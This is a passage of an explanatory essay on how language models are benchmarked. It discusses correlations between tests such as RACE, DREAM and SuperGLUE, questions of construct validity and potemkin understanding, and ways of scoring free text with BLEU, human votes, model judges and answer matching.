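Two models with the same general level can differ on this test only through their remainders. The variances of two independent remainders add up, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.243 + 0.243) ≈ 0.70

Even when the general factor is very strong, the gap between the scores of two equally capable models has a standard deviation 0.7 times that of scores across all models. If scores across all models have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap has a standard deviation of about 10 points.

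In practice, nobody knows a model's general level, only its score on some other test. Two tests with loadings of 0.87 correlate at 0.76. If all the quantities are normally distributed, we can calculate how often a model that leads on one measure will also lead on a second test.

| Size of the lead, in standard deviations | Lead in general level | Lead on one other test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 95% |
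| 1 | 89% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 58% |

A single test is thus a good way to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it is only slightly better than chance at showing which of two similar models is stronger.

Averaging several tests helps because the remainders partly cancel out. Under the same assumptions, one test explains 57 percent of the variation on another, the average of four tests explains 70 percent, and the average of any number of tests could explain at most 76 percent. The defence is therefore much stronger for a small, varied set of tests than for RACE alone. However, the value of 0.87 is only an assumption for SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM, because they are not among the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed.

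### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns suspects that the general factor in language models' scores is mostly a stand-in for their number of parameters, which predicts how a model will do on nearly every test. No single known number does this for people. The data are scores of 4,395 openly available models, with fewer than one billion to more than 140 billion parameters, on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap.

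Kearns predicted each score from the model's size, using an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off at 100 percent. He then compared how far models scored above or below these predictions on different tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for part of the agreement between tasks, but a model that does better than expected for its size on one task still tends to do so on others.

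Kearns then built a model of the scores in which size comes first, several capabilities depend partly on size, and the scores depend on the capabilities:

capability = weight × log(size) + a part unrelated to size

score = loadings × capabilities + an error for that test

Each test has its own error term to account for measurement error. Some researchers extract capabilities with principal component analysis, which has no error term and treats all variation as shared across tests. If one task's odd answer format confuses some models, principal component analysis counts that confusion as part of a capability. With a separate error term, the confusion can be attributed to that task instead.

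An ordinary factor analysis of these scores found one dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variation. Kearns's model, which takes size into account and also converts the scores to a different scale to allow for the S-shaped curve, found three factors with 41, 36 and 14 percent. But the conversion alone was enough to split the dominant factor, since the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent when Kearns left size out. Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion produced by size therefore goes further than the results allow. Kearns's model also predicted held-out tasks with a smaller average error than principal components did, 1.16 compared with 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant.

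One can defend narrow tests without settling this dispute. Even if RACE scores mostly reflected model size, they would still predict other scores that reflect size. The explanation matters more when choosing between two models of the same size, because the relevant correlation is then closer to 0.48 than to 0.64.

### The best models and the saturated tests

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample, not only on the tests. Suppose again that each test has a loading of 0.87, but that the sample now contains only leading models, whose general levels have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1. The general level then contributes a variance of (0.87 × 0.3)² = 0.068, while the remainder still contributes 0.243. The correlation between two such tests is

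0.068 / (0.068 + 0.243) ≈ 0.22

compared with 0.76 in the full sample. The tests are the same as before. Only the gaps in general level have shrunk.

It is harder to say whether this has happened among real models. Krakauer divided models into generations and measured how much of the variation on four benchmarks the largest dimension explained. The share was 92 percent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among four released from September 2024 on. With only four models, a share of 64 percent could easily arise by chance, and Krakauer treats the apparent decline as provisional.

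In a larger comparison, Krakauer removed the effect of release date by fitting a time trend to each benchmark and analysing how far each of 19 models scored above or below it. The largest dimension then accounted for 77 percent of the variation, down from 90 percent. After a similar adjustment by Zhu, the first factor accounted for 60 percent of the shared variation, down from 75 percent, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. A strong general factor remained in both studies, so the tests do not agree merely because later models are better at everything.

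The relations between tests can also change as models change. When Maimon and colleagues used factors derived from 48 older models to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones, the error was three to four times as large as for the older models. They interpreted this as a shift within the same set of skills, but anyone who relies on a few tests still has to keep checking whether those tests predict the others.

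Saturation is a simpler problem, because a test that no longer separates the leading models cannot predict how they differ elsewhere. Krakauer considers a test saturated when scores exceed 90 percent, a level the best systems passed long ago on SuperGLUE. High correlations among the benchmarks of 2026 therefore do not make a saturated task such as COPA useful for comparing leading models. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading in the analysis of 156 models, but it too will stop being informative when every leading model scores near the maximum.

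Easy tests can also distort the factor analysis. The first factor Maimon and colleagues found groups judging film reviews, spotting paraphrases in news text and deciding what follows from a legal contract. They suggest that the news and contract tasks belong together because both are relatively easy for models. If so, the factor reflects both how hard the tests are and what kind of language ability they require.

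### Abilities outside the table

The general factor covers only the tests chosen for the analysis. If those tests all measure reading or programming, no calculation on their scores can show whether the top-scoring models can also do other things.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible exception with Raven's matrices, a test of completing three-by-three grids of shapes. They showed models 140 of these puzzles as pictures, and accuracy correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could well be higher. Qwen3-VL-235B, whose weights are public, solved about 49 percent of the puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 28 percent, while people in an earlier study averaged 81 percent.

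The same researchers averaged scores on these puzzles with scores on two other psychological tests, one of searching boxes without repeating a search and one of sorting cards by a changing rule. That average correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. Averaging can therefore hide an ability that does not follow the general factor, and noticing it requires a separate test.

### Do reading scores predict writing, conversation and other languages?

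A narrow reading test seems to be enough to predict how well models summarise news articles. Maimon and colleagues found that this kind of writing shares a factor with answering questions about a text. The reading tests CoQA and SQuAD load on that factor at 0.88 and 0.85, and the summarising tasks XSum and CNN/DailyMail at 0.86 and 0.81. Burnell and colleagues also found a comprehension factor that combines question answering with XSum. So models that read well also tend to summarise well, at least when another language model, DeepSeek-R1, does the marking, as it did in the study by Maimon and colleagues.

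Summarising is closer to reading than most writing is, because the source text supplies the content. Answering open questions truthfully belonged to a different factor, which Maimon and colleagues named after following instructions and generating text. The two SuperGLUE tasks also fell outside the reading tests' factor. BoolQ shared a factor with medical exam questions, and RTE shared one with other short entailment tasks. A good average on SuperGLUE may therefore be a weaker guide to a model's summaries than a good score on CoQA.

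For conversation, Maimon and colleagues compared their scores for 13 models with people's votes on pairs of answers in Chatbot Arena. The plain average of all 44 task scores correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the votes. One task alone correlated at 0.97: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. This is the best evidence that a narrow reading test can predict how people rate a model's conversation, and it covers more than three times as many models as the earlier comparison within the Llama 2 family.

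But HotpotQA was the best of 44 tasks, and with only 13 models, it probably came first partly by luck. Finding out how much would require checking it on new models. The choice of test also matters a great deal. Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters penalise the skills behind the factor that includes RTE, because models strong in them often give cautious or rigid answers. RTE alone would have been a poor predictor of the votes.

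Conversation can also be measured without votes on chat answers. One of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, τ²-Bench, tests agents that have to solve a problem together with a user. Its scores correlated positively with those on the other benchmarks, but when Zhu grouped the benchmarks by similarity, τ²-Bench was in a group by itself.

Evidence about other languages is even scarcer. Maimon and colleagues leave multilingual tests to future work, and none of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analyse is multilingual. Correlations between English tests are a poor substitute, because two models with the same English scores may have trained on very different amounts of Finnish, and no test in English would reveal the difference.

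## Can any fixed set of tasks measure general language ability?

A correlation between two benchmarks shows that one score can predict the other, but not what either score measures. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it doesn't measure reading ability. Anyone who treats SuperGLUE as a measure of language understanding needs evidence of its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

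### From an ability to a score and back

A test maker names an ability, defines it, chooses tasks that require it and decides how to score them. People who use the test then infer the ability from the score. Each of these steps can fail with SuperGLUE.

The trouble starts with the name, which refers to general language understanding although every task is in English and involves only reading.

Language understanding is even harder to define. Subramonian and Daumé treat it as an essentially contested concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for something people agree is important without agreeing on what it looks like. In their survey, 46 practitioners rated how clearly and consistently their field defines eight narrower tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6, and no task got a 6 from everyone. Ratings for natural language inference, the task behind RTE and CB, ranged from 2 to 6. Coreference,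 the task behind WSC, seemed better defined. Most respondents were academic researchers, and they rated the tasks in general, not SuperGLUE's versions.

The RTE item about Dana Reeve shows how the definition of inference can affect the score. A researcher who thinks inference should include common knowledge could accept the statement about Christopher Reeve's accident. A model that accepts it loses the point because of RTE's definition, even if it read the text correctly.

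In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) mainly criticize the choice of tasks. They would expect a test of general understanding to start from a theory of the skills involved. SuperGLUE's creators instead used practical rules to choose from 30 proposals by colleagues. (Raji and colleagues attribute these proposals to GLUE, although they came from the call for SuperGLUE.) The resulting tasks do not systematically cover implied meaning or negation.

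Scoring can fail even when the task is clear. Subramonian and Daumé's respondents considered machine translation fairly well defined but had a low opinion of its metrics. In SuperGLUE, scoring ReCoRD and MultiRC requires deciding how precise an answer must be, and the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Averaging scores across tasks adds another problem because it treats a percentage point as worth the same on every task. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80 percent accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs 99 percent or more.

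Researchers often take the last step, inferring the ability from the score, without arguing for it. Kearns observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if the results were capabilities. When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called it "an important milestone toward general AI". Microsoft had shown that a model fine-tuned on eight English reading tasks beat an average of crowdworkers' scores.

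### The museum that contains everything

Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "language understanding" is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular purposes. They compare it to the museum in the 1974 Sesame Street book from which they take their title. In the book, the puppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

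The argument has a weak form and a strong form, and the evidence for them differs. The weak form is only that GLUE and SuperGLUE do not justify the general claims people base on them, so someone can accept it and still hope to build a better suite. Four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks test question answering, two test inference, one tests word meanings and one tests pronouns. Together they cover a small part of what people do with language. The suite also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Knowing how "unless" works can help a reader with any text, whereas knowing that a rising sun casts shadows helps with very few. When a model's average score rises, the average does not show which kind of knowledge improved.

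Raji and colleagues defend the strong form of the argument, that no dataset can capture general ability and that adding more tasks would not solve the problem. Knowledge of the world is endless, every dataset reflects someone's point of view, and a text-only test cannot thoroughly examine whether a system understands what another speaker has in mind.

A finite set of tasks can measure a broad ability if it is a random sample from a defined population, just as a pollster can estimate the opinions of millions of voters by interviewing a thousand chosen at random. But nobody has a list of all uses of English, and SuperGLUE's tasks are not a random sample of any population. For a narrower ability, such a population may exist. RACE, for example, comes fairly close to representing the reading questions in English exams for Chinese schools, though it is not a random sample of them.

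Even a complete list of uses would not settle how much each should count. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an example from MMLU, which has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A plain average favours models that are good at law, although there is no reason to think law is the better sign of general intelligence. A language suite would also have to weigh letters against medical notes, and no choice of weights would be neutral. So the strong form is right that no single number measures language ability independently of anyone's purposes. But a broad sample can still be useful, because someone who knows which uses matter can choose the weights accordingly. When most scores rise and fall together, the ranking of models will often depend little on that choice.

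Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete tasks with a stated context. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, including systematically written test items and analysis of a system's errors.

### Four repairs

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also call current practice broken, but they want to repair it. Bowman helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE. He and Dahl defend a narrower aim than the suites' names suggest, namely comprehensive and reliable understanding of everyday text within a specific task, variety of language and topic area. In doing so, they concede much of the weak form of Raji and colleagues' argument. They set out four criteria for benchmarks and believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all of them.

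If a benchmark is valid, a system that clearly beats another on it is better at the task and would also lead on any other reasonable test of that task. The items must therefore cover the full range of language in the chosen area, test every behaviour the task requires, and leave no way to reach near-human scores without those behaviours. RACE covers its area well, since its items are real exam questions. But BERT came close to the crowdworkers' score and still did badly when Si and colleagues added scrambled words to the passages, so a near-human score on RACE was possible without robust reading. BERT never came near the human score on DREAM, so the same experiment is weaker evidence against that test. DREAM's weakness is its range, because its short, tidy dialogues represent exam English better than conversation. SuperGLUE has no single area to cover, so each of its tasks has to be judged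 separately. MultiRC meets the standard poorly, since BERT kept most of its score there when the words of the passage were in random order.

**Reliable labels.** Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless mistakes and unclear instructions from legitimate disagreement, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a study in which about 20 percent of items from several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. DREAM does best on this criterion, since its estimated ceiling is higher than RACE's. Within SuperGLUE, CB leaves out items on which annotators disagreed, which is one of Bowman and Dahl's suggested remedies, but WiC and MultiRC contain many disputable answers. Another remedy is to have models predict how annotators' answers will divide, which requires many more human judgements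 per item.

**Statistical power.** A test should be large enough to detect any difference that matters. For an improvement from 80 to 81 percent, Bowman and Dahl consider a few thousand items enough. An improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of the errors, one in twenty, but they estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as many items. The usual formula for the standard error gives a smaller increase. For a fixed proportional cut in errors, the number of items needed grows with p / (1 − p), where p is the accuracy:

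0.80 / 0.20 = 4

0.98 / 0.02 = 49

That is about twelve times as many, which still means tens of thousands of items. RACE has about 4,900 test questions. At 91 percent accuracy, a one-point gap between two models is about 1.7 standard errors, assuming their results are independent, so RACE can just about separate them. DREAM, with about 2,000 questions, cannot reliably separate them, and SuperGLUE's smallest tasks are far too small. Bowman and Dahl calculate that a test of 500,000 items with ten annotations each would cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour, though they add that training GPT-3 reportedly cost more than ten times as much.

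**Social bias.** All else being equal, a benchmark should favour a model without harmful prejudices. SuperGLUE includes a separate gender-bias test, Winogender, which checks whether a pronoun's gender changes a model's judgement about who it refers to. T5 was far more sensitive to irrelevant gender information than people were. Developers must run this test to get their SuperGLUE results, but most papers don't report the result. RACE and DREAM have no such test. Bowman and Dahl note that a system can understand language well and still be prejudiced, so this criterion concerns what a benchmark encourages more than what it measures.

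### Items written to defeat a model

Researchers can make a saturated benchmark hard again by keeping only items that current models get wrong. In adversarial filtering, they run one or more models on candidate items and discard those the models answer correctly. In the Dynabench project, people write items to fool a particular model. These methods guarantee a low score at first and can remove items with an obvious giveaway.

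Bowman and Dahl object that a test built from one model's failures can favor another model that is different but no better. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated, so they miss only ten of the same questions. On a test made of the 100 questions A missed, A scores 0 and B scores 90, although the two models are equally good. A developer could aim for this result by training a new model on text that A never saw.

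Filtering also removes the kinds of items that the filtering model does well on. If A handles negation reliably, few items about negation remain, and a later model that is bad at negation loses almost no points. Wang and colleagues filtered whole tasks for SuperGLUE in a similar way, keeping those on which BERT scored below people. A model that did worse than BERT on the dropped tasks would lose no points for it.

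Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, prefers deliberately difficult items to ordinary benchmarks, but his purpose is to find where a model's competence breaks down. The items need not be representative for that. They can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it would affect ordinary use. Bowman and Dahl also see a place for occasional contests that compare how hard several systems are to fool, alongside a conventional test.

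### What benchmark makers do in practice

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most published in 2020 or later, and selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Then 29 experts recorded how each selected paper defined, sampled, scored and justified its test.

Of the 445 papers reviewed, 78.2 percent define what they measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the papers use complete real-world tasks. Exact matching, which SuperGLUE also uses, contributes to the score in 81.3 percent. Only 16.0 percent use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4 percent offer evidence that their benchmark is valid.

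These figures depend a good deal on judgement. Most papers had only one reviewer, and where there were two, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. But missing error bars are easy to recognise, so the finding on statistics is probably sound.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. It can be applied to any benchmark, including RACE and DREAM, which fall outside the period and conferences they searched.

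| Advice | SuperGLUE | RACE and DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability and its parts | A broad aim, with no list of skills | Reading comprehension, with samples sorted by type of reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Mixes language with world knowledge | Some answers need no passage |
| Choose representative items | Eight tasks from proposals and earlier suites | Real exams, without pictures or tables |
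| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Reuses existing datasets, with some new human scores | Reuse exams, with faults checked in a sample |
| Prepare for contamination | Private test labels | Public answers |
| Compare models statistically | No margin of error on the main score | Enough items for large differences only |
| Analyse errors | Separate diagnostic sets | Results by question type |
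| Justify validity | Variety of tasks and a gap between BERT and people | Teachers wrote the questions to test students |

Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every item on the checklist. They apply it to GSM8K and find the benchmark generally valid as a test of school mathematics problems, but they have reservations about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. One could say much the same of RACE, which is better evidence of how well a model answers school reading questions than of its English ability in general.

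### Exams written for people

Schools also judge broad abilities from a few dozen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people but may not work for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question reveals the mistake.

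In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the questions in S correctly must therefore have understood the concept. Suppose that people make only two mistakes about haiku, expecting 5-8-5 or accepting any poem of three lines. Then a single 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set, because both groups wrongly accept it. A model that applies the 5-7-5 rule except in poems about trains would correctly reject that poem without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

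They conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's. Their formal result is slightly weaker and shows only that matching misunderstandings are sufficient. An exam would also work for a model with strange misunderstandings if each one made it get at least one question wrong. But the people who wrote the exam had no reason to ensure this, because they were trying to catch students' mistakes.

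To find out whether potemkins occur, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge examples, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to complete a poem in it.

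A second, automated procedure started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and later graded the answers. To catch models that mark every answer correct, the researchers also had the model grade answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of responses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 (1 = guessing) | about 28% |
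| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 (1 = guessing) | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate only for tasks where guessing would be right half the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this inflates the results. But the post also wrongly halves the figures for producing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

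The post's other objections are stronger. Students do memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by also requiring several correct judgements before counting a concept as understood. With this stricter requirement, the models' later answers were only modestly better. The paper gives examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, and the post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but the study had no human comparison group to test this. Some of the material was also open to dispute, such as 40 posts from a Reddit forum that experts labelled for psychological biases.

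*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that understanding comes in degrees, so a difference between people and models does not prove that the models lack an ability. A model that judges 72 percent of examples correctly, when guessing would get 50 percent, has some grasp of the concept. This is a good reason not to call its understanding an illusion, but the exam is still a poor measure, because a correct definition would have suggested a better grasp than the model had. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are no guide to the leading models of late 2026.

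### Do models misread as students do?

RACE and DREAM are exams of this kind. In the story of Alice Brown, the option that she had no money is meant to catch students who believe her excuse. A model with different weaknesses might avoid that option without following the story. DREAM also leaves out some of the original answer options and presents listening questions as text, so even for people it is no longer quite the test that the examiners designed.

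Sühr and colleagues state the requirement in the language of psychological testing, where it is called measurement invariance. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the ability it measures and g a group of test takers. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y, where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know someone's reading ability, it should make no further difference to their chances on any question whether they are a student or a model. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones. A milder conclusion is to check whether the condition holds.

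Nobody seems to have checked whether models answer RACE or DREAM questions the way people do, but there is evidence from similar exams. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 open models with human test takers on 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English and 252 reading questions from American schools. On the easiest Cambridge level, the correlation between a model's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models, so questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too. Models matched people less well on the wrong options. On that same level, only a few very large models predicted people's choices better than a baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally tempting.

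Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, examined which questions separate strong readers from weak ones. For each of 793 Cambridge exam questions, they knew how strongly a correct answer was associated with a high total score among human candidates. They calculated the same figure from the answers of 42 models, each under four prompts. Within each exam level, the two sets of figures had a rank correlation of only 0.231. Part of the mismatch may arise because a question that nearly all the models answer correctly cannot separate them. Still, score differences on such an exam need not reflect the same differences in ability among models as they do among students.

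There is also some evidence that models and students make some of the same mistakes, though far from all. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that when models chose a wrong option, even small ones picked the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would do so a third of the time.

The experiment by Dunietz and colleagues is the closest thing to a potemkin test of RACE itself. In it, XLNet did far worse than people on new questions about two RACE stories. Unlike the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, it compared the model with people, though it used only two readers. Repeating it with a current model and a few hundred RACE passages would show whether a model with a high score still has such gaps.

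## How can writing, conversation and long documents be tested?

RACE is easy to mark because every answer is one of four options. A letter to a landlord, a conversation about a faulty phone or an answer about a whole novel is much harder to mark. SuperGLUE left out writing in 2019 because there was no reliable way to score it automatically. Researchers have since found better ways to score free text, though each has known errors, and now also use them to test conversation and long documents.

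### Counting shared words

In 2019, the standard scores were BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human reference. BLEU emphasises precision (how much of the model's text appears in the reference), while ROUGE, introduced in 2004, emphasises recall (how much of the reference appears in the model's text).

Suppose the reference is "The company will not close the factory this year" and a model writes "The company will close the factory this year". All eight of the model's words occur in the reference, and so do six of its seven two-word sequences, four of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. BLEU takes the fourth root of the product of these shares and applies a penalty because the model's text is one word shorter than the reference:

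BLEU = (8/8 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) × e^(1 − 9/8) ≈ 0.69 × 0.88 ≈ 0.61

The simplest version of ROUGE gives 8/9, or 0.89, because eight of the nine words in the reference also appear in the model's sentence. Both scores are high, although the sentence means the opposite of the reference. The correct paraphrase "The plant is staying open until January at least" shares only the word "the" with the reference, so ROUGE gives it 0.11 and BLEU gives it 0.

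In *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019) describe both of these faults and add a third. The simplest versions of the scores ignore word order, so they can give high marks to scrambled text. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. ROUGE correlated with the ratings at 0.47 and BLEU at 0.31, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.92. RoBERTa had an advantage because it had trained on ratings from the same dataset, but the correlations for ROUGE and BLEU are poor even without that comparison.

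Word-overlap scores such as BLEU are even less suited to conversation, because a remark can have many good replies that share no words. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), BLEU correlated positively with human ratings, but apparently only because so many replies scored zero.

According to Ruder, in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, 82 percent of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020 still reported only BLEU scores, although researchers had proposed 108 alternatives in the previous decade. A crude score can be useful while systems are bad, because it only has to guide research in roughly the right direction, and BLEU is fast, free and the same for everyone. Ruder objects that BLEU can no longer tell the best systems apart. It also gives lower scores in languages with many word endings, since one wrong ending makes the whole word count as a mismatch.

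### Asking people which text is better

People can judge a poem or a letter without any reference text. Chatbot Arena converts visitors' votes on pairs of answers into ratings R, chosen so that the chance of model A beating model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is rated 100 points higher than B, A is expected to win about 64% of the votes and B about 36%. The ratings only compare models with each other, so even the top-rated model may write letters that aren't good enough to send.

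Votes are more informative when some of the texts come from people, because they then compare models with people and not only with each other. *This House Debates AI* set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written debates. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2 percent, which is too close to half to show that either side was better, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance score.

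When people vote on models' answers, their votes depend on what they notice and like. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which should reduce this effect, but it doesn't help voters who can't tell that a confident answer is wrong.

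### Using a model as the judge

Votes are slow to collect, so many developers now have another language model mark the text. They give it the task, the text and usually a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. For a letter to a landlord about broken heating, the rubric might list the date of the fault, a request for repair by a certain day, a polite tone and no invented facts. The model then gives a mark for each point.

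*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. Scott's π, a common measure of agreement, corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement p with the agreement c expected by chance:

π = (p − c) / (1 − c)

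If voters and judge each choose the first text half the time, c is 0.5, and 80 percent agreement corresponds to a π of 0.6. That is less impressive than 80 percent sounds, but people also disagree with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that in the same comparison GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed among themselves. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, three human raters and a model judge marked the same work with the same rubrics, and the judge was about as close to the humans as they were to one another.

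Agreement can be much higher when the rubric covers definite steps rather than taste. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle computer break-ins, compared its three judges with a security expert on 60 checkpoints. The scores correlated at 0.96 and differed by at most one point on 98 percent of the checkpoints. With only one expert, the study can't show how closely a second would have agreed.

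Model judges have several known biases:

- **Position.** When a judge compares two texts, the order in which it sees them affects its choice. Scoring each text separately avoids the problem.
- **Length.** Judges tend to give longer or more structured answers higher marks.
- **Familiar text.** Judges favour text they generated themselves. Later work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* links this to how familiar the text is to the judge, so it may also affect text from other models. SecRespond found little sign of it.
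- **Severity.** Models that grade essays give lower marks than people do and penalise small errors that people overlook. This need not change a ranking, but it matters if there is a pass mark.

A panel of judge models from different companies can cancel out some of these biases. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve, so three leading models may be less independent than three human examiners.

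Model judges can be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that were only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics that had been rewritten for clarity without reference to human marks. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not improve. Anyone who relies on a model judge therefore has to compare it with human markers on the task at hand, because a good result on chat answers may not carry over to essays or medical advice.

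Even the wording of the rubric may be a source of error. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether the wording gives a judge clues to the likely score before the judge has seen any answer. A judge that relied on such clues would be taking a shortcut, as models do when they answer RACE questions from the options alone.

### Matching a free answer to a reference

Short answers are much easier to mark when the marker has a reference answer to compare them with. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions, had models answer in their own words, and gave a second model the reference answer to compare with each response. In the RACE story about Alice Brown, the question would be why she handed the letter back, and the reference answer would be that she already knew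 what was in it. The matching model should accept "The signs on the envelope had told her everything" and reject "She couldn't afford the postage", without needing to read the story.

Chandak and colleagues first tried this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. They marked the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and compared the results with the program's verdicts.

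| Way of marking | Agreement with the program (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| A small model (1.7 billion parameters) compares it with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Multiple choice ranks last because Qwen often picked the right option for problems it could not solve without the options, and such cases made up 85 percent of the disagreements. A very small model that compared answers with a reference answer did better than a judge hundreds of times larger that had no reference answer, which suggests that the reference matters more than the judge's ability.

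The results were similar on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions, when human grades were the standard. This comparison somewhat favours matching, because the human graders also compared each response with the official answer. If the official answer is wrong, the graders and the matching model will both be wrong, but their agreement will still be high.

Removing the options also lowered scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 percent, and the best model tested got about 60 percent right. A benchmark that looks saturated as multiple choice can therefore still separate models when they have to produce the answer. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Several models also changed rank. Chandak and colleagues found that the new method cost no more to run, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

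More than half of the questions were unusable without their options, because they were too vague or had several correct answers. Many RACE questions would also be unusable. "Which of the following is true?" makes no sense without a list, and a question asking for a story's best title can have many good answers. DREAM's question about the man's birthday would work well without options, because only 26 December is correct.

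Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They also say that matching doesn't suit translation or summarising, which have too many acceptable texts to list. Longer writing still needs a rubric or human readers. Translation has the longest history of automatic scoring, and references are still useful there. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at judging whole translation systems, but that scores based on a reference translation did better on individual segments.

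### Taking part in a conversation

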